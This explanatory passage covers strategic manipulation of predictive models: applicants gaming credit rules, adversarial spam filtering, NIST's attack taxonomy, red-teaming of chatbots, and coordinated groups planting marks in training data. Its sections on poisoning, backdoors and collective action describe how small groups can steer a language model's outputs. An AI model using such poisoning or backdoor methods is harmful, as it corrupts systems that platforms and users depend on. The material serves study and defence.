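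A second group is identical except that its members need 8 units of effort for each unit they add to their score. They may have less free time, or no relative who can lend them money to clear a balance before they apply. They will raise their scores by at most 0.125, so with a cutoff of 0.75 the lender accepts only those who start at 0.625 or above, and refuses a quarter of the group's creditworthy members. The group's social burden is 0.5, twice that of the first group. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts the effort that qualified people actually make, which averages 0.125 in the second group and 0.25 in the first. The worse-off group appears to suffer less by this measure because the quarter who are refused make no effort.

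If the groups are equally large and the lender must use one cutoff for both, every cutoff from 0.625 to 0.75 gives the same overall accuracy. Within that range, the lender's only mistakes are wrongly accepting people in the first group and wrongly refusing people in the second. At 0.7, for instance, it wrongly accepts 5% of the first group and wrongly refuses 7.5% of the second. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found this pattern in a more general model in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018). A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, like the bank described earlier, would choose 0.75 and make mistakes only about the second group.

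Higher costs put a greater burden on a group, and Milli and colleagues show that lower feature values for the same true outcome do too. Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay, but one has a score of 0.7 and the other 0.6 because the second applicant's perfect record of paying rent on time isn't in the file. If the cutoff is 0.75, qualifying costs the first applicant 0.2 and the second 0.6.

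Separate cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.625 would be exactly right for the two groups, but the law may forbid them where the groups differ by race or sex. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) suggests that the decision-maker instead adjust how much it values different results. In a simulated example where 40% of one group and 60% of the other were qualified, such an adjustment reduced both manipulation and unfairness and left the decision-maker only slightly worse off. The example's parameters were chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often an adjustment would work this well.

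### Gaming and real improvement

Now suppose the changes are real rather than cosmetic. Applicants can raise their scores only by paying off debt, and each unit gained makes them that much more reliable. With a cutoff of 0.5, people who start between 0.25 and 0.5 pay off debt, become creditworthy and repay their loans. The lender makes no mistakes and lends to 75% of applicants. With a cutoff of 0.75 it also makes no mistakes, but it lends only to the top half, and people between 0.25 and 0.5 have no reason to improve. Comparing the two rules on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

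The stricter rule can even have effects that seem to justify it. Hilgard describes a college that sets one test-score cutoff for groups that should have different cutoffs. If the college is very reluctant to admit unqualified students, the group with lower scores may decide that studying for admission isn't worthwhile. Its members then stay unqualified, so the refusals look correct in the college's records.

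Whether people respond to a scoring rule by improving or by gaming it depends partly on the rule's weights. A lender might score applicants on two features, their record of on-time payments and their amount of unused credit. An hour of budgeting adds two points to the payment record and one to unused credit. An hour of moving balances between cards adds three points to unused credit and nothing to the payment record. If the lender gives the payment record a weight of 1 and unused credit a weight of 2, budgeting adds 4 to the score and moving balances adds 6, so applicants move balances. If the lender swaps the weights, budgeting adds 5 and moving balances adds 3, so applicants budget.

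Some tricks work whatever weights the lender chooses. An applicant might spend an hour persuading a relative to add them to an old, well-kept account, which adds three points to the payment record and two to unused credit. An hour of budgeting adds less to both features, so no positive weights will make it the better use of the time. The lender would have to find a feature that the trick doesn't affect. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out exactly when a decision-maker can steer people towards a chosen kind of effort. As they summarise the result in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, if any reasonable rule can do this, so can a simple linear one, which is a weighted sum of features like the one above.

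To choose the weights well, the lender must know which features affect repayment and which are only correlated with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2019 that designing such incentives therefore requires finding causes, which prediction alone doesn't do. In practice the two kinds of feature are often hard to separate. A 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. People who save for that reason are responding to the lender's rule, but their savings may also help them repay.

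Even pure gaming may give the lender useful information if the people who find it easiest to meet the rule also tend to be the ones the lender wants. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case like this, and manipulation improved predictions even for a rule that was not designed to account for it. "Adversary" is a fair name for an applicant whose changes are both cosmetic and uninformative, but the lender usually has to find out whether the changes are of that kind.

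### Penalising a model for bad advice

People also treat a predictive model as advice when nobody is deciding anything about them. If a heart-risk formula gives alcohol a negative coefficient, so that drinking lowers the predicted risk, a doctor may suggest a daily glass of red wine, although experiments offer little support for this. Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a way to train models that are safer to follow. Hilgard was one of them, and the method, *lookahead regularisation*, became a chapter of her dissertation. (Regularisation means adding a penalty to the loss to discourage an unwanted kind of model.)

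The method starts with a guess about what people will do with a model f:

x′ = x + ηΓ(∇f(x))

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. Γ keeps only the features that a person can change, such as debt but not age, and η sets how far people move. A second model then estimates a range for the outcome at x′, from ℓ′ to u′, that should contain the true outcome with a chosen confidence. Training picks the f that minimizes:

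Σ (f(x) − y)² + λ Σ max(0, y − ℓ′)

The first sum is the usual squared error. The second is zero for anyone whose outcome after the change would be at least as good as it is now, even at the low end of the range. If a person's outcome is 0.6 now and the range after the change runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the person will probably gain, but the penalty is still 0.1. A larger λ puts more weight on safe advice relative to accuracy.

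The second model has to be separate from f. If f were used to evaluate its own advice, training could remove the penalty by making f predict excellent outcomes where there are no data to test those predictions. The range must also be reliable for people after they change, so the second model gives more weight to recorded cases that resemble the changed ones. If a type of case makes up 5% of the records but would make up 20% after everyone follows the advice, each such case gets a weight of four. The advice depends on f, the ranges depend on the advice, and f depends on the ranges, so training updates each part in turn.

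In the first of three experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues used invented data on the curve y = −x² plus some noise, with most points to the left of the peak. When people took small steps, an ordinary model's advice worked well and the penalty had no effect. With larger steps, the ordinary model's advice took people over the peak and down the other side, while the lookahead model traded some accuracy for good results. With very large steps, lookahead failed too, because there was too little data where people ended up.

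The second experiment predicted the quality of wines from 13 features. When the winemaker could change only some of them, following the most accurate ordinary model made the wines worse on average, and only about 40% improved. With lookahead, 100% improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. Lookahead mainly altered the coefficients of the changeable features, sometimes reversing their sign, and made small compensating changes to the others. When the winemaker could change every feature, improving the advice reduced accuracy. The third experiment predicted the progression of diabetes from ten patient features, two of which, body mass index and a noisy blood measurement, could be changed. The ordinary model gave the blood measurement little weight because it added little to the prediction. Lookahead gave it more weight and improved outcomes at about the same accuracy.

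No winemaker or patient followed any of this advice. The outcomes after each change came from a more flexible model, fitted to all the data and treated as the truth. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn against drawing specific conclusions about wine or diabetes from the results.

The method also assumes that no unrecorded cause influences both the features and the outcome. Suppose that people with secure jobs tend to hold more credit cards, and that the lender records the cards but not the job security. Each extra card goes with one more point of job security. Each point of job security raises the chance of repaying by 3 units and each card lowers it by 1, so the records show a gain of 2 units per card. An applicant who opens a card to get a better decision, with no change in job security, becomes 1 unit less likely to repay. The second model would not catch this, because it learns from the same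 records. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that past data cannot test the assumption, and that the method could make things worse if it is false. A lender with serious doubts would need a trial in which some applicants, chosen at random, get the advice.

### Whether people respond as the theory expects

Both the game and lookahead need a description of how people react. In the game, applicants know the rule and how hard it would be to change their behaviour, and they choose the best response. Björkegren and colleagues tested this on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for a week in which the app classified the person as a high earner.

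The researchers first measured what it costs people to change their habits. In some weeks they paid people for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent. They assumed that costs rise with the square of the change, so a person paid β per unit of a behaviour changes it by β/α, where α is the cost parameter for that behaviour. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. People also differed, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times easier to game the app than someone at the 10th.

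These costs went into a new training objective, which chooses the rule that fits best after people have responded to it:

minimize the average of [y − β₀ − β(x + β/α)]²

Here x is the person's natural behaviour, and the formula extends to several behaviours. The ordinary rule for identifying high earners paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. With measured costs of 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, the formula predicts about one extra call and 11 fewer texts a week. If people cut their texts that much to be paid more, the rule soon becomes a poor guide to income. The new rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, which reduces the predicted drop to three texts a week.

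Participants' responses depended on what they knew. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who were told only to act like high earners tended to do the opposite, making about 7 fewer calls and sending 14 more texts. Those who saw the formula changed in the right direction, making about 12 more calls and sending 16 fewer texts. But the standard errors were about as large as the changes, so the experiment gives weak support to the idea that people make a precise best reply.

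The rules' errors are clearer. The table combines three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity). The error is the typical gap between what a rule paid and what it should have paid, and the average payment was about $3.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Designed for manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by no more than 8%, based on comparing the new rule when published with the ordinary rule when secret. But the new rule had slightly lower error than the ordinary one even when both were secret, and publishing the new rule raised its error by 13%.

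The experiment is closer to real lending than a simulation is, but the stakes were small and the predictions poor. The three-feature rule for income explained only about 2% of the differences between people, and the rule for intelligence less than 1%. Participants also had more help than most applicants get. People in focus groups struggled with decimals (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an appendix to a later version of the study), so the app quoted rules in whole numbers, such as 3 shillings for every 10 texts. It also had sliders that showed the payment for any mix of behaviour. A bank that publishes its coefficients in a legal notice should expect a weaker response, at least until websites start to explain them.

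### Keeping the rule secret

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain the model when its accuracy falls. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach in an example they chose to show how it can fail. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. The first retrained rule had an error of 626, the second 8.4 and the third 4.4. Retraining took about a thousand rounds to come close to 1.94, the error that the manipulation-aware rule reached at once. When the designers misjudged how hard it was for people to change their behaviour, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 10.8, still far lower than the ordinary rule's. If the company trained only on the latest round's data, the rules alternated without settling, as in the last row of the bookshop table.

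Secret rules also leak, often to people who can exploit them. Officials in Colombia disclosed the eligibility rule for a social programme to local officials, and Camacho and Conover found manipulation worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. People sometimes change their answers when they have only a hint of the rule. In Indonesia, after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, households under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

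In the earlier lending example, suppose the lender keeps a cutoff of 0.5 secret, but 30% of applicants find it out. Informed applicants with scores from 0.25 to 0.5 inflate them, and the lender wrongly accepts 7.5% of all applicants. Creditworthy applicants don't need to raise their scores. If the lender instead publishes a cutoff of 0.75, it makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants spend an average of 0.25 raising their scores. A secret cutoff of 0.75 is worst for them, because the lender refuses those between 0.5 and 0.75 who don't know to raise their scores. Once more than half of applicants know the rule, a secret cutoff of 0.75 is more accurate for the lender than a secret cutoff of 0.5.

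A lender may not be free to keep its decision rule secret. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. The 2026 appendix suggests that a company can publish its rule with little loss of accuracy if it first redesigns the rule to account for manipulation. For income, the predicted error is $3.57 for the ordinary rule kept secret, $3.88 for the same rule published and $3.59 for the redesigned rule published. Those figures come from the fitted model of behaviour. An earlier version of the rules did less well with real participants, and the comparable error rose from $3.24 to $3.66.

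Designing such a rule normally requires an experiment to measure costs, which few companies could run. The appendix tests a cheaper alternative, a survey with hypothetical questions. The survey estimate for the cost of changing the number of texts sent was about 100 times the measured figure, but the rule built on the survey still had a predicted error of $3.64 when the rule was made public, much closer to the best rule's error than to the ordinary rule's.

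Policymakers often take a simpler route and drop any feature that people can manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection*, motivated by the formulas that set payments to private health insurers in the United States, points out that researchers do not understand well when this reduces prediction error. A feature that takes money or effort to fake still carries information, and the Kenyan rule kept outgoing texts at about a quarter of their former weight.

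Lenders can also decide feature by feature which weights to publish. Publishing the weight on unpaid debt is safe if paying off debt makes people more reliable, and it tells refused applicants what to do next. Nobody becomes a better borrower by learning the weight on evening texts. But an applicant refused because of a secret feature cannot tell whether the lender recorded it correctly.

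## Attackers, hired testers and organised groups

A borrower who inflates a credit score wants a loan, and would gain nothing if the lender's model stopped working. Other people target the model itself. A criminal may want a bank's fraud detector to miss stolen cards, or a hospital's model to reveal whose records it was trained on. A tester looks for the same faults because the model's owner pays to hear about them first. Freelancers may agree to edit their profiles together so that a job platform's model learns to favour them. Hilgard discusses adversaries only as people who react to a classifier's decisions about them, but criminals, testers and organised groups also act against what a model is trained to do, and they call for different responses from its designers.

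### Spam filters and their opponents

Email filters were among the first models to face determined opponents. A common type, naive Bayes, scored each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then added up the scores. Spammers padded their messages with words common in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own gains and costs.

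In this game, the spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one point for each added word, so it should never add more than 20 words. The filter gains a point for each correct decision and loses a point for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game. When that penalty is 10, the filter should block a message only if the odds that the message is spam are above (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1.

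An ordinary filter asks how often spam looks like the message x′ in front of it. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed asks how often spam would look like x′ after a spammer had disguised it as cheaply as possible:

P(x′ | disguised spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and one legitimate message in 1,000 looks like x′ but only one spam message in 100,000 does. The ordinary filter calculates the odds of spam as 1 to 100 and lets the message through. But if x′ is the easiest disguise for 3% of all spam, the actual odds are about 30 to 1, and the new filter blocks it.

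Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the simulated spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words, the new filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

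These results overstate the new filter's performance, because the simulated spammer assumed it was facing an ordinary filter. In a longer version of the game, the spammer studied the filter's latest decisions before each move. The new filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, but its average score kept alternating between two values. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate email.

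Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knew everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple linear filters, which suggests that a filter's owner can't rely on secrecy for long.

### Aims, stages and knowledge

Research on such attacks has since spread well beyond spam. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers posted online between 2021 and July 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes their classification as voluntary guidance. The classification sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive, such as a fraud detector, or generative, such as a chatbot), the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's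 aim, abilities and knowledge. The table gives a simplified version of the aims and stages.

| Aim | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: to stop others from relying on the system | Corrupt the data or the model so that it performs badly in general | Send inputs that use up time or energy |
| Integrity: to get the output the attacker wants | Corrupt the data so that the model fails on chosen cases, or on cases with a hidden pattern | Alter an input so that the model misjudges it |
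| Privacy: to learn something confidential | Not the focus of the classification | Find out whose records trained the model, recover the records, or copy the model |
| Misuse (generative systems only): to get harmful help | Not listed | Get round the restrictions on the system |

In *poisoning*, an attacker poses as one of the people who supply training data in order to corrupt it. In *evasion*, the attacker poses as an ordinary subject and alters an input after the system is deployed. A *backdoor* attack requires both roles, because the attacker must plant a hidden pattern in the training data and later present a case that contains it. Attackers can also tamper with ready-made models that other organisations download and build on, so a lender may inherit a fault that none of its staff could have introduced.

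Attacks range from *white-box*, where the attacker knows the training data and the details of the model, to *black-box*, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but still recommend white-box testing because it shows how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker.

### Training for the worst case

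Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the cases as recorded. Worst-case training minimizes the average loss after an opponent has changed each case in the most damaging way:

minimize over θ: E[ max ℓ(θ; x′, y) over all x′ in S(x) ]

Here S(x) is the set of changes to x that the designer thinks an attacker could make. For each training case, the software searches S(x) for the change that most worsens the current model's performance. It then adjusts the model to do better on the changed cases and repeats the process. If the search takes ten steps per case, training takes roughly ten times as long.

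This opponent does as much damage as possible whether or not anyone gains from it, whereas the applicant in the lending game changes a file only when a loan is worth more than the effort. The objective can therefore be too pessimistic, and using it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary cases.

Worst-case training can lower a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it. In a made-up example, a bank tests two fraud detectors on 100 fraudulent and 100 honest payments. Model A relies on a signal that fraudsters can change, and model B on one that they cannot. If no fraudster changes the signal, A classifies 95 of each kind correctly and B 85, for totals of 190 and 170. If every fraudster changes it, A catches no fraud and its total falls to 95, while B's stays at 170. Worst-case training therefore chooses B, although B is ten percentage points less accurate when nobody interferes. If a share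 q of fraudsters change the signal, A makes 190 − 95q correct decisions, so B is more accurate only when q is above about 21%.

Worst-case training protects only against changes inside S(x), and the search may miss the worst of those. Tests of a defence can likewise miss the strongest attack. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time shows that the highest possible success rate is at least 2%, but sets no upper limit. Testers who try five known attacks that each succeed 2% of the time will report 2%, even if a determined attacker could use a sixth that succeeds 60% of the time. A more convincing test uses *adaptive attacks*, which skilled people design with full knowledge of the defence, though even these can only show that a defence fails, not that it is secure.

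A mathematical proof of security would be stronger, and modern cryptography often has one. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that researchers have begun to publish proofs that some common defences can't fully work. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

### Testers whom the owner appoints

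An owner who wants adaptive attacks has to find people to make them, and appointing testers to play the attacker is called red-teaming. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes how red-teaming has broadened from security flaws to include harmful, biased and misleading output. Testers may use an attacker's methods, but they have the owner's permission and report what they find.

Before hired testers start, the owner has to tell them which system they may attack, what methods they may use, and what counts as a failure. Defining failure is often the hardest part. For example, whether a shopping assistant fails by recommending a used child car seat depends on the seat's condition and the marketplace's rules. Testers without this information will report harmless answers and miss dangerous ones.

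The testers then need to record enough for somebody else to repeat each finding. For a chatbot, this means the whole conversation, the model's version and settings, and how often the attack worked, because the same input can produce different answers. If an attack succeeds on 30% of tries and developers make a change that does nothing, a single retest still has a 70% chance of failing. The chance that ten retests all fail is under 3%. Four practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* wanted to know what the testers had covered, how they had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after a repair.

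Testers therefore also need someone who has the authority to change the model or delay its release and who will act on their findings. Otherwise, red-teaming produces a list of weaknesses that would be useful mainly to an attacker.

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a low success rate can reflect the testers as much as the system. In the same paper's experiment with a shopping assistant, attacks by testers without AI help succeeded 4.0% of the time on average, compared with 14.2% for testers with it. If each attack has an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attacks will all fail about 13% of the time, and testers would need 74 attacks to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

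For ordinary use, a test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 300 randomly chosen customer conversations contain no failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. With 100,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 1,000 failures daily. The limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their conversations at random. They need to find only one input that works, and can then use it repeatedly. A report of no failures is most informative if the testers were skilled, knew the defences and had plenty of time, and if it lists what they tried.

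### Public exercises and the strain on testers

Companies have also invited outsiders to attack their systems. In 2021 Twitter ran a "bias bounty", asking the public to find faults in its image-cropping software. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies. They got past the chatbots' restrictions and obtained instructions for illegal activities. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, the US government and NIST have since launched nationwide exercises with more structured methods.

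A large crowd has more varied experience than a small expert team, and everyday users find failures that experts overlook. But participants choose what to attack, so the number of successes at a public event is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot fails. A one-off event also does not show whether a repair worked. The practitioners in the 2026 paper wanted the same attacks run again after each change, which requires a permanent programme.

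Testing can also harm the testers. Content moderators read disturbing material that others have written, but testers may have to invent it, for example by imagining what an abuser would ask for and then reading the answer. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* counts this psychological burden among the main limits on human testing. An employer can reduce it by letting testers refuse topics and by limiting their hours on the worst ones. Keeping records of attacks also helps, because software can rerun them after a repair, so no one has to write them again. Full automation would spare people more, but automated attackers miss harms specific to a field and may share the blind spots of the model they test.

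### Groups that change their data together

A single freelancer who edits a profile has almost no effect on a model trained on a million profiles. A group may have a large effect, because training responds to recurring patterns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups whose members agree on how to change their own data, and called this *algorithmic collective action*. The group predicts how a company's training will respond to its members' data, which reverses the lending game, where the lender predicts how applicants will respond to its rule.

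In their main example, the group wants the model to connect some inconspicuous mark, such as an invisible watermark in a video, with a favourable label, such as "high quality". Members add the mark to their data and, where they can, give it the favourable label. The success S is the chance that the trained model gives the favourable label to a randomly chosen person's data once it carries the mark. If α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already has the mark, then for a company whose model fits its data perfectly:

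S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

For any marked record, the model weighs the group's examples, which all have the favourable label, against everyone else's. The group can lose only on kinds of record where everyone else's examples outweigh its own, meaning that α times the record's frequency in the group's data is less than (1 − α) times its frequency in ordinary data. These records' share of the group's data is therefore at most (1 − α)/α times their share of ordinary data, which is itself at most ξ.

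The rarer the mark, the fewer members a group needs. Solving for α gives the share that guarantees a 90% success rate:

| Ordinary records that already have the mark | Share of the data the group needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 33% |

On a platform with a million users, 1,000 people are enough in the first row and about 333,000 in the last.

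Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each résumé showed, varying the number of altered résumés in the training data. When they changed both text and label, they consistently controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the dataset, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the résumé text of people who already had the target skill, they needed about 10% of those people, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The target skill then appeared among the model's predictions but was not reliably its first choice.

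Models trained for longer were easier to steer, as the theory predicts, because a model that fits its data more closely also learns the group's pattern more closely. Building a better model therefore doesn't by itself make a platform safer. The researchers altered a stored dataset, so the experiment shows what a coordinated group could do, but not whether real freelancers would manage to organise one.

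Organising is difficult partly because outsiders can share the benefits. Suppose joining has a cost c, each member gets a benefit equal to the group's success rate S, and an outsider gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S − c > γS, or S > c / (1 − γ). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, people should join once the success rate passes 0.4. If outsiders get 90%, the success rate would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so nobody joins out of self-interest. This problem applies to planted marks, because anyone who learns the mark after training can add it without having helped.

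*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) links a group's control over predictions to its members' income. If promotion by the platform raises a member's revenue by β, and the mark doesn't affect customers, the group's average gain is at least S(α) × β. With a success rate of 0.9 and promotion worth £200 a month, members gain an average of at least £180 a month. This assumes they would otherwise get no promotion, so members whom the platform would have promoted anyway gain less. The formula also leaves out the losses of freelancers who are displaced from the top of the search results.

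### Several groups at once

Several campaigns usually run at the same time. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers groups with different goals on the same platform. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note that real movements tend to split into groups with different sizes and strategies even when they share an overall aim.

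The formula for a single group shows that users who want the same result have a lower guaranteed success rate if they split up. Suppose they make up 0.06% of all users, and each possible mark already appears in one record in 10,000. If they all use the same mark, their guaranteed success rate is 83%. If they split into three equal groups with different marks, each group's guarantee falls to 50%. The loss can be larger when groups compete over the same mark. If 0.3% of users attach one label to a mark and 0.2% attach another, the model learns the larger group's label and the smaller group gets nothing, although it would have had a 95% guarantee on its own.

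*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) sets out a general theory for such cases, but it assumes that each group is a random sample of the population before it acts, which is not true of drivers in one city or musicians in one genre. Groups also rarely know what the others are doing, so Battiloro and colleagues derive guarantees that a group can calculate from partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and strategies. They check that these guarantees hold for models trained on altered synthetic and US census data.

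A group also has to estimate quantities such as ξ from its own members' data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) studies this problem and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. It adds that a learning algorithm that withstands any single manipulator may still fail against an organised group.

### When a designer should resist

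Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people may legitimately coordinate to serve their own interests when these differ from a company's. They acknowledge that their results are close to research on poisoning and backdoors. A platform that looks only at its data can't tell a workers' campaign from a fraud ring. Members of a campaign still work against the model's objective and so take the role of adversary, but that doesn't determine whether they are in the wrong.

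One consideration is whether a tactic deceives anyone. Some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the platform's algorithm doesn't count the share as a vote for the content. They deceive nobody about who they are or what they think. A freelancer who adds an invisible mark to a truthful résumé doesn't mislead clients directly either, but one who also claims a false skill does. In the résumé experiments, changing labels in this way was by far the more powerful strategy. A group that kept to true labels needed at least two to ten times as many résumés and got a weaker result.

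A group can also withhold its data, which researchers call a data strike. A strike involves no falsehood, but it takes far more people than adding a shared mark to the data. If a random 0.1% of users stop contributing, the remaining data look almost the same as before. The same 0.1% could control how the model treats everyone who uses a particular mark by adding it to their own data, provided the mark is rare enough.

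It also matters who loses from a campaign. A campaign by ride-hailing drivers to raise fares takes money from passengers or the company, while one that promotes little-known musicians may push equally obscure musicians down the list. Members have a stronger case if the platform controls their working lives and offers no other way to object. Hardt and colleagues cite research linking algorithmic control of gig workers to low pay, isolation and exhaustion.

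Designers should resist false labels where other people rely on them, most obviously on a platform that matches nurses with patients. The most precise defence is to check labels against independent evidence, such as qualifications or completed jobs, because this leaves honest coordination alone. Reducing the influence of all rare patterns is a blunter defence, since a rare pattern may come from a real minority, such as the 0.3% of freelancers who write in a less common language. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise and limits how far any one record can change a model, raises a similar concern. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action against companies that use it. Since the method weakens rare signals by design, it is likely to make organising harder for workers as well as for attackers, whatever the company's reason for adopting it.

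Some campaigns need no defence. Hardt and colleagues also describe groups that want a model to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive personal characteristic. To do this, members would have to supply the labels the model would predict without that information. A platform that agrees with the group can remove the feature. If it disagrees, it should be able to explain why the feature is worth keeping.

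## People who take the cases the machine passes on

A model's designers can look for cases it gets wrong, as attackers do, and have a person decide those cases instead. This person is called a fallback and decides without the model's advice, unlike someone who reviews every output. To choose the cases well, the designers must know how reliable the model is, how good the person is and how much time she has.

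### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for passing cases on in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and passing a case on costs c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, using that answer costs 1 − p on average. Passing the case on is cheaper if 1 − p is greater than c, which rearranges to:

p < 1 − c

With c at 0.15, the model decides only the cases where its confidence is at least 0.85. In a yes-or-no decision, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if c is 0.5 or more, the model never passes anything on. A model that can decline cases in this way is usually said to have a *reject option*.

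It is often hard to estimate c. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes an alternative called selective prediction, in which the designers fix the share of cases that the model must decide and then minimize its error rate on those. A lender with 1,000 applications a day and enough staff to review 200 could set the cutoff at the confidence level that a fifth of past applications fall below. Those past applications should not come from the training data, since models tend to be too confident about cases they were trained on.

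*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a model to decline a case, ambiguity and novelty, and a confidence cutoff deals only with ambiguity. A case is ambiguous if the recorded features don't settle the outcome, as when two loan applicants have identical files but only one repays. More records of the same kind won't help, though a loan officer who can phone an employer might. A case is novel if it differs greatly from anything in the training data, and the model may then be confident and wrong. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those it was trained on. Such a system needs a separate check of how much a new case differs from the training data.

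### Comparing the person with the machine

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case the model passes on. But a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the officer, and then handing it over wastes her time. *Learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, also estimates how likely the person is to be right on each case.

Suppose three people apply for loans, an error costs 1 and asking the officer costs 0.05.

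| Applicant | Model's confidence | Officer's chance of being right | Expected loss if the model decides | Expected loss if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With c at 0.15, Chow's rule passes the second and third applicants to the officer, for a total expected loss of 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.70. If we instead compare the last two columns, only the third applicant goes to the officer, and the total is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.55. If the model decided all three, the total would be 0.65, so Chow's rule does worse here than having no officer.

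That comparison is a little unfair to Chow, because a c of 0.15 leaves out most of the officer's errors. Her average expected loss, including the cost of asking, is about 0.28. With c at that level, Chow's rule also passes on only the third applicant. But no single c works if the officer's strengths differ from the model's. Suppose she is right about the second applicant with probability 0.95 and about the third with probability 0.55. The best plan is now to pass on the second and keep the third, for a total expected loss of 0.55. A confidence cutoff always passes on the third applicant before the second, so the best it can achieve is 0.65.

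Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the general rule. The system passes on a case with features x if

E[ℓ(model) − ℓ(person) | x] ≥ c

where ℓ is the loss from each one's answer and c is now only the cost of asking.

### Why training needs a special loss

The designers want to minimize the number of errors plus the cost of asking a person. Training adjusts a model in small steps, but a small step usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which direction to adjust the model. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute, and a poor substitute can lead the system to pass on the wrong cases.

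Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, set out the loss that Madras and colleagues used. For each case it is:

(1 − s) × CE + s × (1 if the person was wrong, 0 if right) + s × γ

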